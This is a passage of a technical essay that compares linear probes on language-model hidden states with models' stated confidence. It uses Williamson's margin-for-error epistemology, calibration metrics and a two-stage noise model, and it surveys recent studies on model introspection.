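# Internal probes and verbal self-reports: which has the smaller margin for error about what a language model knows

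## Margins for error, probes and stated confidence

Large language models answer some factual questions reliably, get others wrong every time, and get many right only now and then. Researchers have two ways to judge whether a model knows an answer without looking the answer up. They can use a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and turns it into a probability. Or they can ask the model how sure it is and take the number or phrase it gives as its stated confidence, which research papers usually call verbalized confidence. Both methods go wrong most easily on questions that the model half knows. It is an open question whether stated confidence goes wrong on a wider range of these questions than the probe does. If so, putting self-knowledge into words adds a second margin for error to the probe's.

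A model asked the same trivia question in ten separate conversations might answer correctly in six and wrongly in four, because it picks each word partly at random. Its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is then 0.6. A probe read just before each answer might give something near 0.6, while the model, asked how sure it is, might write 90 out of 100. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind. Asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, the open model Qwen3-14B answered York (the correct answer is Glasgow) and put its confidence at 85, while the paper's probe gave 0.665.

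The model in the ten conversations narrowly counts as knowing the answer if the boundary between knowing and not knowing is a pass rate of 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. At the usual 95% level, six successes in ten are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.88. With the boundary at 0.5, the probe's 0.6 and the stated confidence of 90 are both on the correct side, but either could be there by luck, in which case it would not amount to knowledge.

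### The margin-for-error principle

The philosopher Timothy Williamson built a theory of knowledge around that last thought in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Human powers of discrimination are limited, so a judgment counts as knowledge only if it has some room to spare. *Iterated Knowledge*, a book about knowing that one knows, gives the principle for a person looking at a tree: if you know that the tree is not x − 1 feet tall, then it is not x feet tall. Let the tree be exactly 100 feet tall. Then the onlooker does not know that it is not 99 feet tall, even if she believes so and is right, but she may well know that it is not 50. The general form, as Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, puts it, is that someone knows a thing in one case only if it is also true in sufficiently similar cases. (Applied again to knowledge about one's own knowledge, the principle takes a further slice each time.)

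Williamson's most discussed use of this principle was to apply it to knowledge of one's own mind. Descartes thought that nothing in one's own mind is hidden from oneself, a view Williamson had already attacked in an earlier paper, *Cognitive homelessness*. Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. Someone in a position to know faces no obstacle to knowing, so if they do what they can to decide the matter, they know. Being in pain and feeling cold look like good candidates for luminous conditions.

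The argument against them starts with a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very gradually and feels hot by noon. She concentrates the whole time on whether she feels cold, so she knows that she feels cold whenever she is in a position to know it. If the morning lasts six hours, it can be divided into 21.6 million milliseconds. The version in *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) then runs as follows.

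1. At dawn the woman feels cold.
2. Assume that feeling cold is luminous. Then at every millisecond at which she feels cold, she knows that she does.
3. By the margin-for-error principle, if she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.
4. From 1 and 2, she knows at dawn that she feels cold. From 3, she feels cold a millisecond later. From 2 again, she knows it then too, and so on through the morning, until it follows that she feels cold at noon.
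5. At noon she does not feel cold.

The assumptions cannot all be true, and Williamson rejects the one in 2. This means that at some point in the morning the woman feels cold but cannot know it, however closely she attends to how she feels.

This looks like the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain seems to make the difference. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, reports Williamson's reply. Step 3 starts from *knowing* that one feels cold and delivers only *feeling* cold, so its instances do not chain together without luminosity to link each millisecond to the next. Williamson therefore rejects luminosity. The conclusion is also limited, because the cases in which knowledge fails all lie close to the boundary. At dawn the woman knows that she is freezing, and the argument does not rule out a model knowing that it knows an answer it gets right 99 times in 100.

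The argument depends on step 3, and the critics have a good objection to it. Williamson supports the step with a safety requirement: a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. But as Berker notes, safety rules out false *beliefs* in nearby cases, so a nearby case in which the proposition is false doesn't violate safety if nobody there believes it. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. Then she has no false belief that she feels cold in any nearby case, and safety gives no reason to deny that her last true belief is knowledge.

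Srinivasan fills this gap by claiming that when people believe something in one situation, they have some disposition to believe it in any very similar situation. A person who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks "that is a lot of marbles" would be disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman stops believing she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold, she could easily have had the same sensations at that millisecond and kept the belief. That false belief would have been close enough to her last true one to make the true one unsafe. Srinivasan's premise is much weaker than the rule that anyone who believes something now will still believe it a millisecond later, which would imply that the woman still believes at noon that she feels cold.

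Some critics answer that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are so closely linked that neither can outlast the other. Srinivasan responds by restating the argument in terms of degrees of confidence. In this version, knowing something requires that it be true in every similar case where one's confidence is the same or only slightly lower. Srinivasan's example is Henrietta, who watches a full glass drain. She counts as believing that it is at least half empty once her confidence reaches 80%, which happens exactly when the glass is half empty, so all her beliefs are true. Just before that point, though, she was 79% confident of something false, and if she had been making many decisions at once that depended on it, she would have acted on the falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan concludes that at exactly half empty Henrietta does not yet know. Berker objects that this standard demands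 perfect reliability and leads to skepticism; Srinivasan replies that even a poor judge of glasses still knows plenty when the level is far from half. The dispute over the word "knowledge" may have no clear resolution, but the practical question seems easier, since the difference between 79% and 80% would hardly matter to someone relying on Henrietta's confidence.

Srinivasan grants that Henrietta would know in every case if her confidence jumped from 0 to 80% at the exact halfway point. So whether there is a margin for error depends on how a creature's confidence changes at the boundary. Researchers can measure this in language models by taking questions with known pass rates and finding how far from the boundary a reading has to be before it is dependable. For calculations, "dependable" can conveniently be defined as right 95% of the time.

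### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so even a short question produces hundreds of hidden states, and their numbers have no labels such as "confidence".

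A probe looks for a label that fits. Xi and colleagues had their models reason about 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia, and answer them. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 700 samples by hand to make sure of the grader. For each answer they took the hidden state *h* at the last token before the answer began, when the written reasoning was already over. They then fitted this formula:

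*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The function σ squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the *w* and *b* that make the following penalty, averaged over the graded answers, as small as possible, with *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one:

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

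An extra charge on large weights keeps the probe from memorizing its training set. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

A researcher fitting a probe also has to make choices such as which layer and token to read, and making them on the test questions would make the probe look more accurate than it is. Xi and colleagues used separate TriviaQA questions to make these choices, and chose layer 24 for Qwen3-14B. They then tested on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and 1,000 from each of three other collections not used in training. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, instead combine the hidden states of many tokens, in the simplest version by averaging them, reasoning that any single token holds a compressed and filtered record of what came before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes that read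 the model's states before it works out its answer with probes that read them afterward.

Srinivasan's premise about dispositions holds for a linear probe because similar hidden states must get similar readings. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so the readings for two hidden states *h* and *h′* can differ by at most ¼ × ‖*w*‖ × ‖*h* − *h′*‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If a question just above the boundary produces nearly the same hidden state as a question just below it, the probe will barely separate them unless its weights are very large, and large weights also amplify noise. The internal reading therefore has its own margin for error, even when no one asks the model for a verbal report.

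A probe is trained on thousands of graded answers, whereas a model asked to state its confidence usually gets no such training. A good probe shows that the information is present in the model and can be extracted by a trained probe, but not that the model itself uses it.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers most often ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Xi and colleagues told their models to think step by step about how confident they were, then give the answer and a score from 1 to 100. A model generates this score token by token, like any other text, so the score can differ between two runs on the same question, and sometimes the model gives no usable score. Xi and colleagues therefore also record coverage, the share of answers for which a method yields a score.

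A second method has models express their confidence by choosing from a set of phrases. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first had models answer multiple-choice questions with four options. In a separate pass, they showed each model the question and its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten verbal grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. The models were therefore rating an answer they had already given, whereas Xi's models weigh their confidence in the same text in which they look for the answer.

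In the third method, Kumaran and colleagues asked the same questions again without mentioning confidence and added a fifth option, to pass. They modeled the chance of passing as a logistic function, the same σ as above, of the model's earlier confidence and the difficulty of the question. The fitted curve gives the level of confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or pass, and how sharply its behavior changes around that level. Whether a model passes thus depends on both its confidence and its threshold. A cautious model may pass as often as an ignorant one, and it is impossible to distinguish them from their choices alone. The wording of the prompt also matters. Kumaran and colleagues warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and told it that it was better to be safe than sorry.

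### Four targets

A confidence of 0.6 can be an accurate estimate of one quantity and a poor estimate of another. Four such quantities are easy to confuse, and comparing a probe with a stated confidence means little until we specify which quantity each is meant to estimate.

The first target is whether a statement is true. "Glasgow was a European City of Culture in 1990" is true no matter which model reads it or how often. A classifier that sorts true sentences from false ones is meant to measure this.

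The second target is whether this particular answer is right. In the ten conversations from the start, it is 1 six times and 0 four times. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on labels of this kind.

The third is the pass rate on the question, which stays at 0.6 across all ten conversations. It depends on the model, the question and the test conditions. Kumaran and colleagues measured something close to it for GPT-4o, as the share of 20 runs that the model got right when the order of the answer options varied. They distinguished this from the model's confidence on a single run, and they point out that even for a perfectly calibrated model the two agree only on average over runs. A pass rate describes what the model would do over many attempts, so perfect access to the network's hidden state at one moment might still leave some doubt about it.

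The fourth target is the model's internal confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues define as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. Only a report of this estimate is strictly a report about an internal state. If a model's internal confidence in an answer is 90% but its pass rate is 60%, a report of 90% describes its internal state accurately but overstates its ability, while a report of 60% gets its ability right but its internal state wrong. Overconfidence in the ordinary sense therefore doesn't prove poor introspection.

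Testing the fourth target requires independent access to the internal state, which is hard to get. A probe trained on right and wrong answers finds whatever predicts correctness, which may not be the quantity the model uses to produce its verbal report, if there is a single such quantity. One way to avoid this problem is to choose a domain where researchers can inspect the internal state. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) does this for grammar, among other things. It judges the answers of 21 open models to questions about language against each model's own linguistic knowledge, which researchers can measure directly, rather than against a grammar book.

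Most studies of confidence score both the probe and the model's stated confidence against the second target. This fairly compares how well each predicts errors, but it bears only indirectly on the second margin, because a report can score badly either by distorting the internal signal or by accurately reporting a different one.

### Calibration and sorting

Three scores recur in this literature. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence departs from success. Xi and colleagues sort all answers by confidence into ten bins of equal width, 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compute

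ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |average confidence in bin b − share of right answers in bin b|

where *n*_b is the number of answers in the bin and *n* the total. Zero is perfect.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. As Sarfati and colleagues note, rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so a signal can sort answers well despite poor calibration, or be well calibrated without sorting them at all.

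The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. It reflects both qualities at once. Put answers that received the same confidence *p*_g into one group, and write *a*_g for the share of right answers in that group and *a* for the share overall. Then the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ (*n*_g / *n*)(*p*_g − *a*_g)² − Σ (*n*_g / *n*)(*a*_g − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

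The first part is the squared calibration error. The second, resolution, lowers the score and is large when the groups differ in how often they are right. The third depends only on how hard the questions were for the model.

The three rows show different ways of assigning confidence to the ten attempts described at the start, six right and four wrong. The last part of the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row.

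| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Calibration part | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 to five (four right), 0.4 to five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 to the six right, 0.85 to the four wrong | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The constant forecast in the first row has no calibration error, but it cannot pick out the wrong answers. The forecast in the last row is grossly overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Replacing 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0 would make it flawless. Relabeling cannot help the first forecast separate them, because it gives every answer the same number. ECE, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence of how much information a signal carries about which answers are right.

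A perfect reading of the pass rate would also produce exactly the first row for ten attempts at one question. That row is therefore faultless when measured against the third target but useless against the second. The ordinary AUROC pools answers to all questions, so a signal can score well on it just by telling easy questions from hopeless ones. To separate the two targets, Xi and colleagues also compute a within-question AUROC, which compares only right and wrong answers to the same question.

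That pooling hides most of what happens at the boundary. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions once. It would always get 45 of them right and always get another 45 wrong. The other ten are at the boundary, where it succeeds half the time, and in this test it gets five of them right. A signal that gives 1, 0 and 0.5 to the three groups has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.995. If the signal instead ranks the boundary answers backwards, giving 0.3 to the right ones and 0.7 to the wrong ones, the AUROC falls only to 0.990.

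## Theory: when a report is less exact than the state behind it

AUROC is barely affected by what happens at the boundary, so it doesn't reliably show how far from the boundary a reading becomes dependable. That distance is easy to calculate in a simple two-stage model. The network first forms an internal signal, which contains some error. It then turns the signal into a stated confidence, which can add further error.

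### The two-stage model

Let *x* be the signed distance of a question from the boundary: positive if the language model knows the answer, negative if it does not, and zero on the boundary itself. The internal signal *s* and the report *r* are then

*s* = *x* + *e*₁

*r* = *a* + *b* · *s* + *e*₂

The errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent and follow normal distributions centered on zero, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The constant *a* is the shift, which is positive if the language model is overconfident. The slope *b* is positive and is how far the report moves when the signal moves by one unit. The error *e*₂ is readout noise, which is variation in the report that does not come from the signal.

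Someone who can read the signal directly will judge that the language model knows the answer whenever *s* is above zero. For a question at distance *x* above the boundary, this judgment is right with probability Φ(*x*/σ₁), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, the reader is right 95% of the time once *x* reaches

1.645 · σ₁

and the same distance applies below the boundary. A reader who has only the report, but who has learned *a* and *b* from other questions, can undo both:

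(*r* − *a*) / *b* = *x* + *e*₁ + *e*₂/*b*

The variances of independent errors add up, so the margin for the report is

1.645 · √(σ₁² + σ₂²/*b*²)

Let σ₁ = 1, so that distances are in units of the signal's error, and let σ₂ = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5. Dividing the readout noise by the slope gives 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 unit of *x*, the same size as the signal's error. The margin therefore grows from 1.645 for the signal to 1.645 × √2 ≈ 2.33 for the report. The second margin is the difference, about 0.7.

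Either error alone would require a margin of 1.64. Together they require 2.33, less than the sum of 3.29, because independent errors often partly cancel. If σ₂ were half as large, the report's margin would be 1.84, only 12% wider than the signal's. A second margin will therefore be hard to detect unless putting the signal into words is about as noisy as the signal.

A reader can correct for a small slope by rescaling the reports, but rescaling also magnifies the noise. With *b* = 0.25, the margin in the example would be 3.68. A language model that reports all its confidence levels between 85 and 95 can therefore have a wide margin even if noise shifts its reports by only a point or two.

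Suppose the reader doesn't know about a shift of *a* = 0.5 and credits the language model with the answer whenever *r* is above zero. Since *r* is above zero when *x* + *e*₁ + *e*₂/*b* is above −*a*/*b* = −1, the apparent boundary lies at −1 instead of 0. The reading is dependable only when *x* is at least 2.33 from that point, so the margin is 3.33 below the true boundary and 1.33 above it. This overconfidence leaves the width of the unreliable band at 4.65 but moves the band toward questions that the model cannot answer. At *x* = −0.5, the reader will wrongly credit the model with the answer 64% of the time.

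Guggenmos and Wyart (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, built a similar but richer model for people who judge a stimulus and then rate their confidence. The person's decision rests on a noisy internal value, and confidence is a transformation of the size of that value. More noise enters either when the person reads the value or when they report the resulting confidence. If the scale is squeezed, noise from the reading step shrinks with the signal, so stretching the scale back does no further damage. Stretching does enlarge noise from the reporting step, as it does *e*₂ in the example. The model gives bias its own parameters, separate from noise. On human data, its noise estimate did not depend on how well people did the task, unlike the usual measures of self-knowledge.

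### Rounding

In the two-stage model, *r* can take any value, but language models mostly report one of a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six large models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on academic questions, math problems and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 in 68.4% of cases.

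How much rounding widens the margin depends on where the favorite numbers lie. In the worked example with the shift corrected, if the language model rounds its report to the nearest whole number, a report of 0 covers everything from −0.5 to 0.5, which is −1 to 1 in units of *x*. A reader who sees a 0 cannot tell which side of the boundary the question is on. If the reader concludes that the model knows the answer only when the report is at least 1, and that it doesn't only when the report is −1 or less, the margin grows to 3.33 on both sides. But if the favorite numbers are −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and so on, the boundary falls exactly between two of them and rounding does not widen the margin.

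| Reading (σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 0.5, *b* = 0.5) | Margin below the boundary | Margin above it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal signal | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Report, shift corrected | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Report, shift of 0.5 left in | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Corrected report, boundary between two favorite numbers | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Corrected report, favorite number on the boundary | 3.33 | 3.33 |

A yes-or-no answer is the coarsest form of report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activations of language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer every time, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. However, its confidence in those answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. These reports were about tampering, not factual knowledge, but a coarse report about knowledge can probably also hide information that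 a finer report from the same model contains.

Dai and Wang also found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for rounding. They scored each scale by meta-*d*′/*d*′, a ratio from psychology that is supposed to compare how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the subject does the underlying task. But they calculated both halves of the ratio from the same confidence scores and grades. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that a ratio calculated this way does not measure self-monitoring, and dropped it from a later version of the paper for that reason.

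### Telling shift, readout noise and a wrong target apart

If a probe outperforms stated confidence on the same answers, the reports may be consistently too high or too low, contain readout noise, or track something other than the internal signal. Researchers can distinguish these explanations, but not from a single score.

A shift alone raises calibration error but doesn't change AUROC, because it keeps the scores in the same order. In the worked example, the signal correctly ranks a question at *x* = 1 against one at *x* = −1 92% of the time, and the report does so 84% of the time, whatever the value of *a*. A researcher can remove a shift by fitting a correction on some questions and applying it to others. The correction must keep different scores different. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) notes that some methods reach a calibration error near zero by flattening the differences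 between scores. Retraining the language model to give better numbers is also risky, because a method that improves only ECE or only AUROC can make the other worse, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out.

A shift can look like noise in two cases. First, strong overconfidence can push reports to the top of the scale, so answers that should have received different numbers all get 100 and no rescaling can separate them. Dai and Wang saw something close to this when they raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and the models' reports stayed bunched near the top. Second, the shift may differ between subjects, such as being large for history and small for chemistry, which lowers AUROC over the whole test set but not within either subject.

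Readout noise lowers AUROC, and rescaling cannot restore it. Most of the loss comes from questions near the boundary. In the example, both the signal and the report almost always put questions at 5 and −5 in the right order. If the noise comes from the random choice of tokens, researchers can measure it by asking for the report repeatedly while keeping the answer fixed, and they can reduce it by averaging. Averaging four reports would cut the margin in the example from 2.33 to 1.84. Averaging would not reduce the rounding that Dai and Wang found, because their models always chose the most probable token, so repeating a question should give the same number.

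Grading mistakes can also distort AUROC. Cacioli found that an automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. Correcting the grades lowered the AUROC of one confidence signal for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.855 to 0.792. A difference of a few hundredths between a probe's AUROC and a report's therefore means little unless someone has checked the grades.

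A report with a wrong target follows some other quantity *t* in place of *s*:

*r* = *a* + *b* · *t* + *e*₂

For example, *t* might be how plausible the answer looks, which is how *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) interprets the stated confidence of the models it tested. Plausible answers are right more often than implausible ones, so such a report does better than chance, and its AUROC could be the same as that of a noisy reading of *s*. But its errors are systematic. They recur when the model is asked again, and anyone who knows *t* can predict them. Whether two answers get the same report depends on whether they look equally plausible, not on whether their internal signals match.

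To run this test, researchers need a measure of *t* and a set of answers on which *s* and *t* disagree, such as plausible mistakes. They can also look for both quantities inside the network. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses 3,000 TriviaQA questions to fit two probes at each layer and token position examined. One predicts whether the answer is right, and the other predicts the confidence that the model will state. If the second probe did well at layers and positions where the first did badly, that would suggest a wrong target, because readout noise alone would not add any signal there for the second probe to detect.

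### What a report can contain

In the two-stage model the report is always at least as noisy as the signal. This is a special case of a theorem in information theory, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(*x*; *s*) is the average number of bits by which learning *s* reduces one's uncertainty about *x*. If *r* depends on *x* only through *s*, then

I(*x*; *r*) ≤ I(*x*; *s*)

No calculation on *s* can add information about *x*. If the questions in the worked example are normally distributed around the boundary with a standard deviation of 2, the signal carries ½ log₂(1 + 4/1) = 1.16 bits about *x*, and the report carries ½ log₂(1 + 4/2) = 0.79 bits. The shift does not affect either number.

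Real signals leave a lot of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Cacioli calculated how much the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer reduced this uncertainty. On TriviaQA, the reduction ranged from 15% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 30% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, and a report that used only this signal could not reduce the uncertainty further.

The data processing inequality does not rule out stated confidence being more accurate than a probe. It limits the report to the information in the whole state from which the network computes it, which includes hidden states at many layers and tokens. A linear probe usually reads only one of these hidden states, by one fixed rule. Its output is also computed from the whole state, so the inequality sets the same upper limit on the probe and the report and does not rank them.

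A linear probe can do no better than chance even when the hidden state determines whether an answer is right. Suppose the state contains two independent numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the answer is right exactly when they are equal. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂. Right answers score ±(*w*₁ + *w*₂) and wrong answers score ±(*w*₁ − *w*₂). Both sets of scores are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights. A later layer that multiplies the two numbers can separate all the right answers from the wrong ones, and the report can use the result.

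Real hidden states are unlikely to be this contrived, but a probe's results do depend on which layer it reads. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, linear probes recovered information about confidence most easily from the middle of the network, typically around layers 16 to 24, and their calibration often got worse in the last layers. Ferrara's probes improved with depth. At earlier layers they detected tampering with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, and at deeper layers they made no errors on new trials. The layers in between added no new information about the tampering, but they made the existing information easier to extract with a weighted sum. A model that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report tampering was correct on all 200 test trials, which is better than the probes at earlier layers and no better than those at deeper layers.

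A report can also draw on things that happened after the probe took its reading. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares several ways of predicting whether a model will answer correctly. P(True), the probability that a model gives to its own answer being correct, did better than a linear probe on the hidden states. But the model assigns P(True) after it has written an answer, while the probe is applied before there is one. On the same questions, the same models' ratings of how likely they were to know the answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, were no better than chance.

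Research on people offers a more general reason why a report might do well. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, suppose that a person's decision and their confidence rest on two separate but correlated internal variables. The confidence variable could be a noisy copy of the decision variable, but it need not be. Having two variables would explain how people can notice a mistake as soon as they have made it, which is impossible if their confidence rests only on the evidence behind the choice. If a language model's report combined *s* with a second signal that was equally noisy but had independent errors, and added no readout noise, its margin would fall to 1.645/√2 = 1.16, and the second margin would be negative.

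### Whether each level of knowledge needs a further margin

Williamson argues that people can know something without knowing that they know it. His argument about repeated margins does not assume random noise. *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge* (Égré, 2006) sets out his example, in which the nearsighted Mr. Magoo looks at a distant tree and judges its height. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. He has also thought about his eyesight, and knows that if he knows the tree is not *i* inches tall, then it is not *i* + 1 inches tall either. Suppose that whenever he knows something, he knows that he knows it. He can then deduce that the tree is not 1 inch tall, then that it is not 2 inches tall, and so on until he "knows" that it is not 66 inches tall. But 66 inches is its true height, so Williamson rejects the supposition.

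If each level needs the same margin *m*, then knowing requires a distance of *m* from the boundary, knowing that one knows requires 2*m*, and *n* levels require *n* · *m*. With a margin of one inch, Magoo can have 65 levels of knowledge that the 66-inch tree is not 0 inches tall, but not a 66th. *Iterated Knowledge* considers avoiding this limit by letting the margin vary with the height of the tree. The margins could then shrink, and margins of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2.

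Williamson's margins add up in full, while the errors in the two-stage model partly cancel, because the two answer different questions. A report on whether the language model knows the answer has its boundary at *x* = 0 and, in the worked example, needs a margin of 2.33. A report on whether the internal signal is dependable has its boundary at 1.64, where the signal becomes dependable. For this second report to be right 95% of the time, the question has to be another 2.33 beyond that boundary, at 3.97. Someone who only wants to find out what the model knows does not need the extra distance.

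Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré objected in 2004 that Williamson's argument treats two kinds of knowledge as one. Magoo *sees* that the tree is not 0 inches tall, but he knows the limits of his eyesight by reflection. If he sees that the tree is not *i* inches tall, he can work out that it is not *i* + 1 inches tall. But he has not seen this second fact, and he can apply his knowledge of his eyesight only to what he sees, so the deduction stops after one step. On this view, perception and reflection are separate modules, each with its own reliability. Judging by eye that a chair is less than two meters tall is safe only if the chair is well under two meters, but according to Égré, knowing that one has made this judgment does not seem to require the same margin for error.

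Égré considers the objection that people sometimes seem to perceive the limits of their own perception, as when someone at the eye doctor cannot tell an O from a D. He replies that the blur is visual but the judgment about it is not. Showing that reflection has no margin of error of its own is harder. Égré relies on cases where someone goes straight from seeing rain to judging "I see rain", and he adopts the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's suggestion that two mental systems might be "tuned to each other" so that they switch at the same moment. Égré and Leitgeb both treat whether this happens as at least partly an empirical question.

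This reply fits language models well. They compute a stated confidence at least partly after they compute the answer. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding that models compute the stated confidence from a representation that they form while answering and keep until someone asks. The later step is in effect a module, and σ₂/*b* is its unreliability. With perfect tuning, σ₂ would be 0 and only the first margin would remain. But logic alone doesn't require σ₂ to be either zero or large in a network trained to predict text.

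Égré also argues that margins for error apply only to inexact knowledge. Knowing that 5 is prime does not require 6 to be prime. A language model that has already written "confidence: 80" can copy the number exactly, with no margin. Getting a number out of a hidden state that varies continuously is much more like judging the height of a tree.

Berker attacks the repeated margin on different grounds, suggesting that a state and the belief about it may be partly made of the same thing. In his example, which resembles Henrietta and her glass, a woman's confidence that she feels cold falls exactly as the feeling does, so the belief and the feeling end at the same instant. He defends her last moments of belief as reliable by comparing her to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No real light changes color instantaneously, but people can build one reliable enough to depend on.

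Berker accepts that this defense fails for beliefs about the temperature outside, since such a belief could change at exactly the right moment only by luck. He accepts that it would also fail for feelings if introspection were like an eye turned inward. A report that a network computes from an earlier hidden state is much closer to the inward eye, because the hidden state and the words are separate events and the computation between them can go wrong. Berker's point may still apply to the model's confidence before it is reported. If a language model's internal confidence simply is a pattern in its hidden state, the two cannot differ, though the model can still misreport that confidence in words.

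A built-in link is most plausible for beliefs about one's own beliefs. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people who want to know whether they believe a claim usually consider whether it is true. Their confidence that they believe the claim might then match their confidence in the claim, or it might jump from 0 to 1 at the point where they are confident enough to count as believing it. Neither would add a margin in the two-stage model, because matching means *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and no readout noise, and the jump is an extreme form of rounding with the cut exactly on the boundary.

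When someone asks a language model how sure it is, the model might do what Evans describes and work through the question again without consulting its earlier signal. The error in its report would then come from the second attempt, not the first. The report could be accurate about *x* without being a reading of *s*, so a narrow margin of error would not prove that the model had read its own internal state.

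## Comparisons over whole test sets

The most direct evidence on the second margin comes from studies that score a probe and the model's stated confidence on the same questions. Nearly all of these studies pool results over a whole test set, so they cannot measure the margin itself. They can show whether stated confidence does worse than the probe because of a shift or because it separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

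### Early comparisons, 2022 to 2024

The first evidence that language models hold more information about their own accuracy than they put into words came a few years ago, from much weaker models than today's. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. One measure, P(True), was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, and it improved when the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question. The other, P(IK), for "I know", estimates how often the model will answer correctly, based on the question alone. The researchers added an output layer to the model and trained it on which questions the model had answered correctly. After training on trivia, P(IK) could also predict which math and code questions the model would get right, but it was poorly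 calibrated on them.

A trained readout like P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability but different training data, and found that the models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They fed true and false statements to two models, recorded the hidden states at five layers, and trained a small nonlinear neural network to tell the true statements from the false ones. They trained it on five topics and tested it on another, so it could not succeed by memorizing a subject. The network predicted whether a statement was true, not whether the model would answer a question correctly.

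*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared a probe of this type with stated confidence in eight open models. It measured both by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Random guessing scores the share of positive cases on this measure, instead of 0.5. On 13,600 statements, half of them true, the probe scored at least 0.1 higher than stated confidence in every model except the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. The gap was wider when the models had to say in advance whether they knew the answer to a question, and most models' stated confidence on that task was close to chance or below it.

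Mahaut and colleagues pointed out that the probe had the advantage of training, and expected the gap to shrink as models got better at following instructions. The probe's score fell by 0.15 to 0.31 when they applied it to statements built from a different collection. Rewording a statement barely changed the probe's reading for many facts, but for some the readings had a standard deviation of up to 0.5. In the two-stage model, this variation belongs to *e*₁, the error in the internal signal, because the model gave no report.

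### Confidence before and after answering

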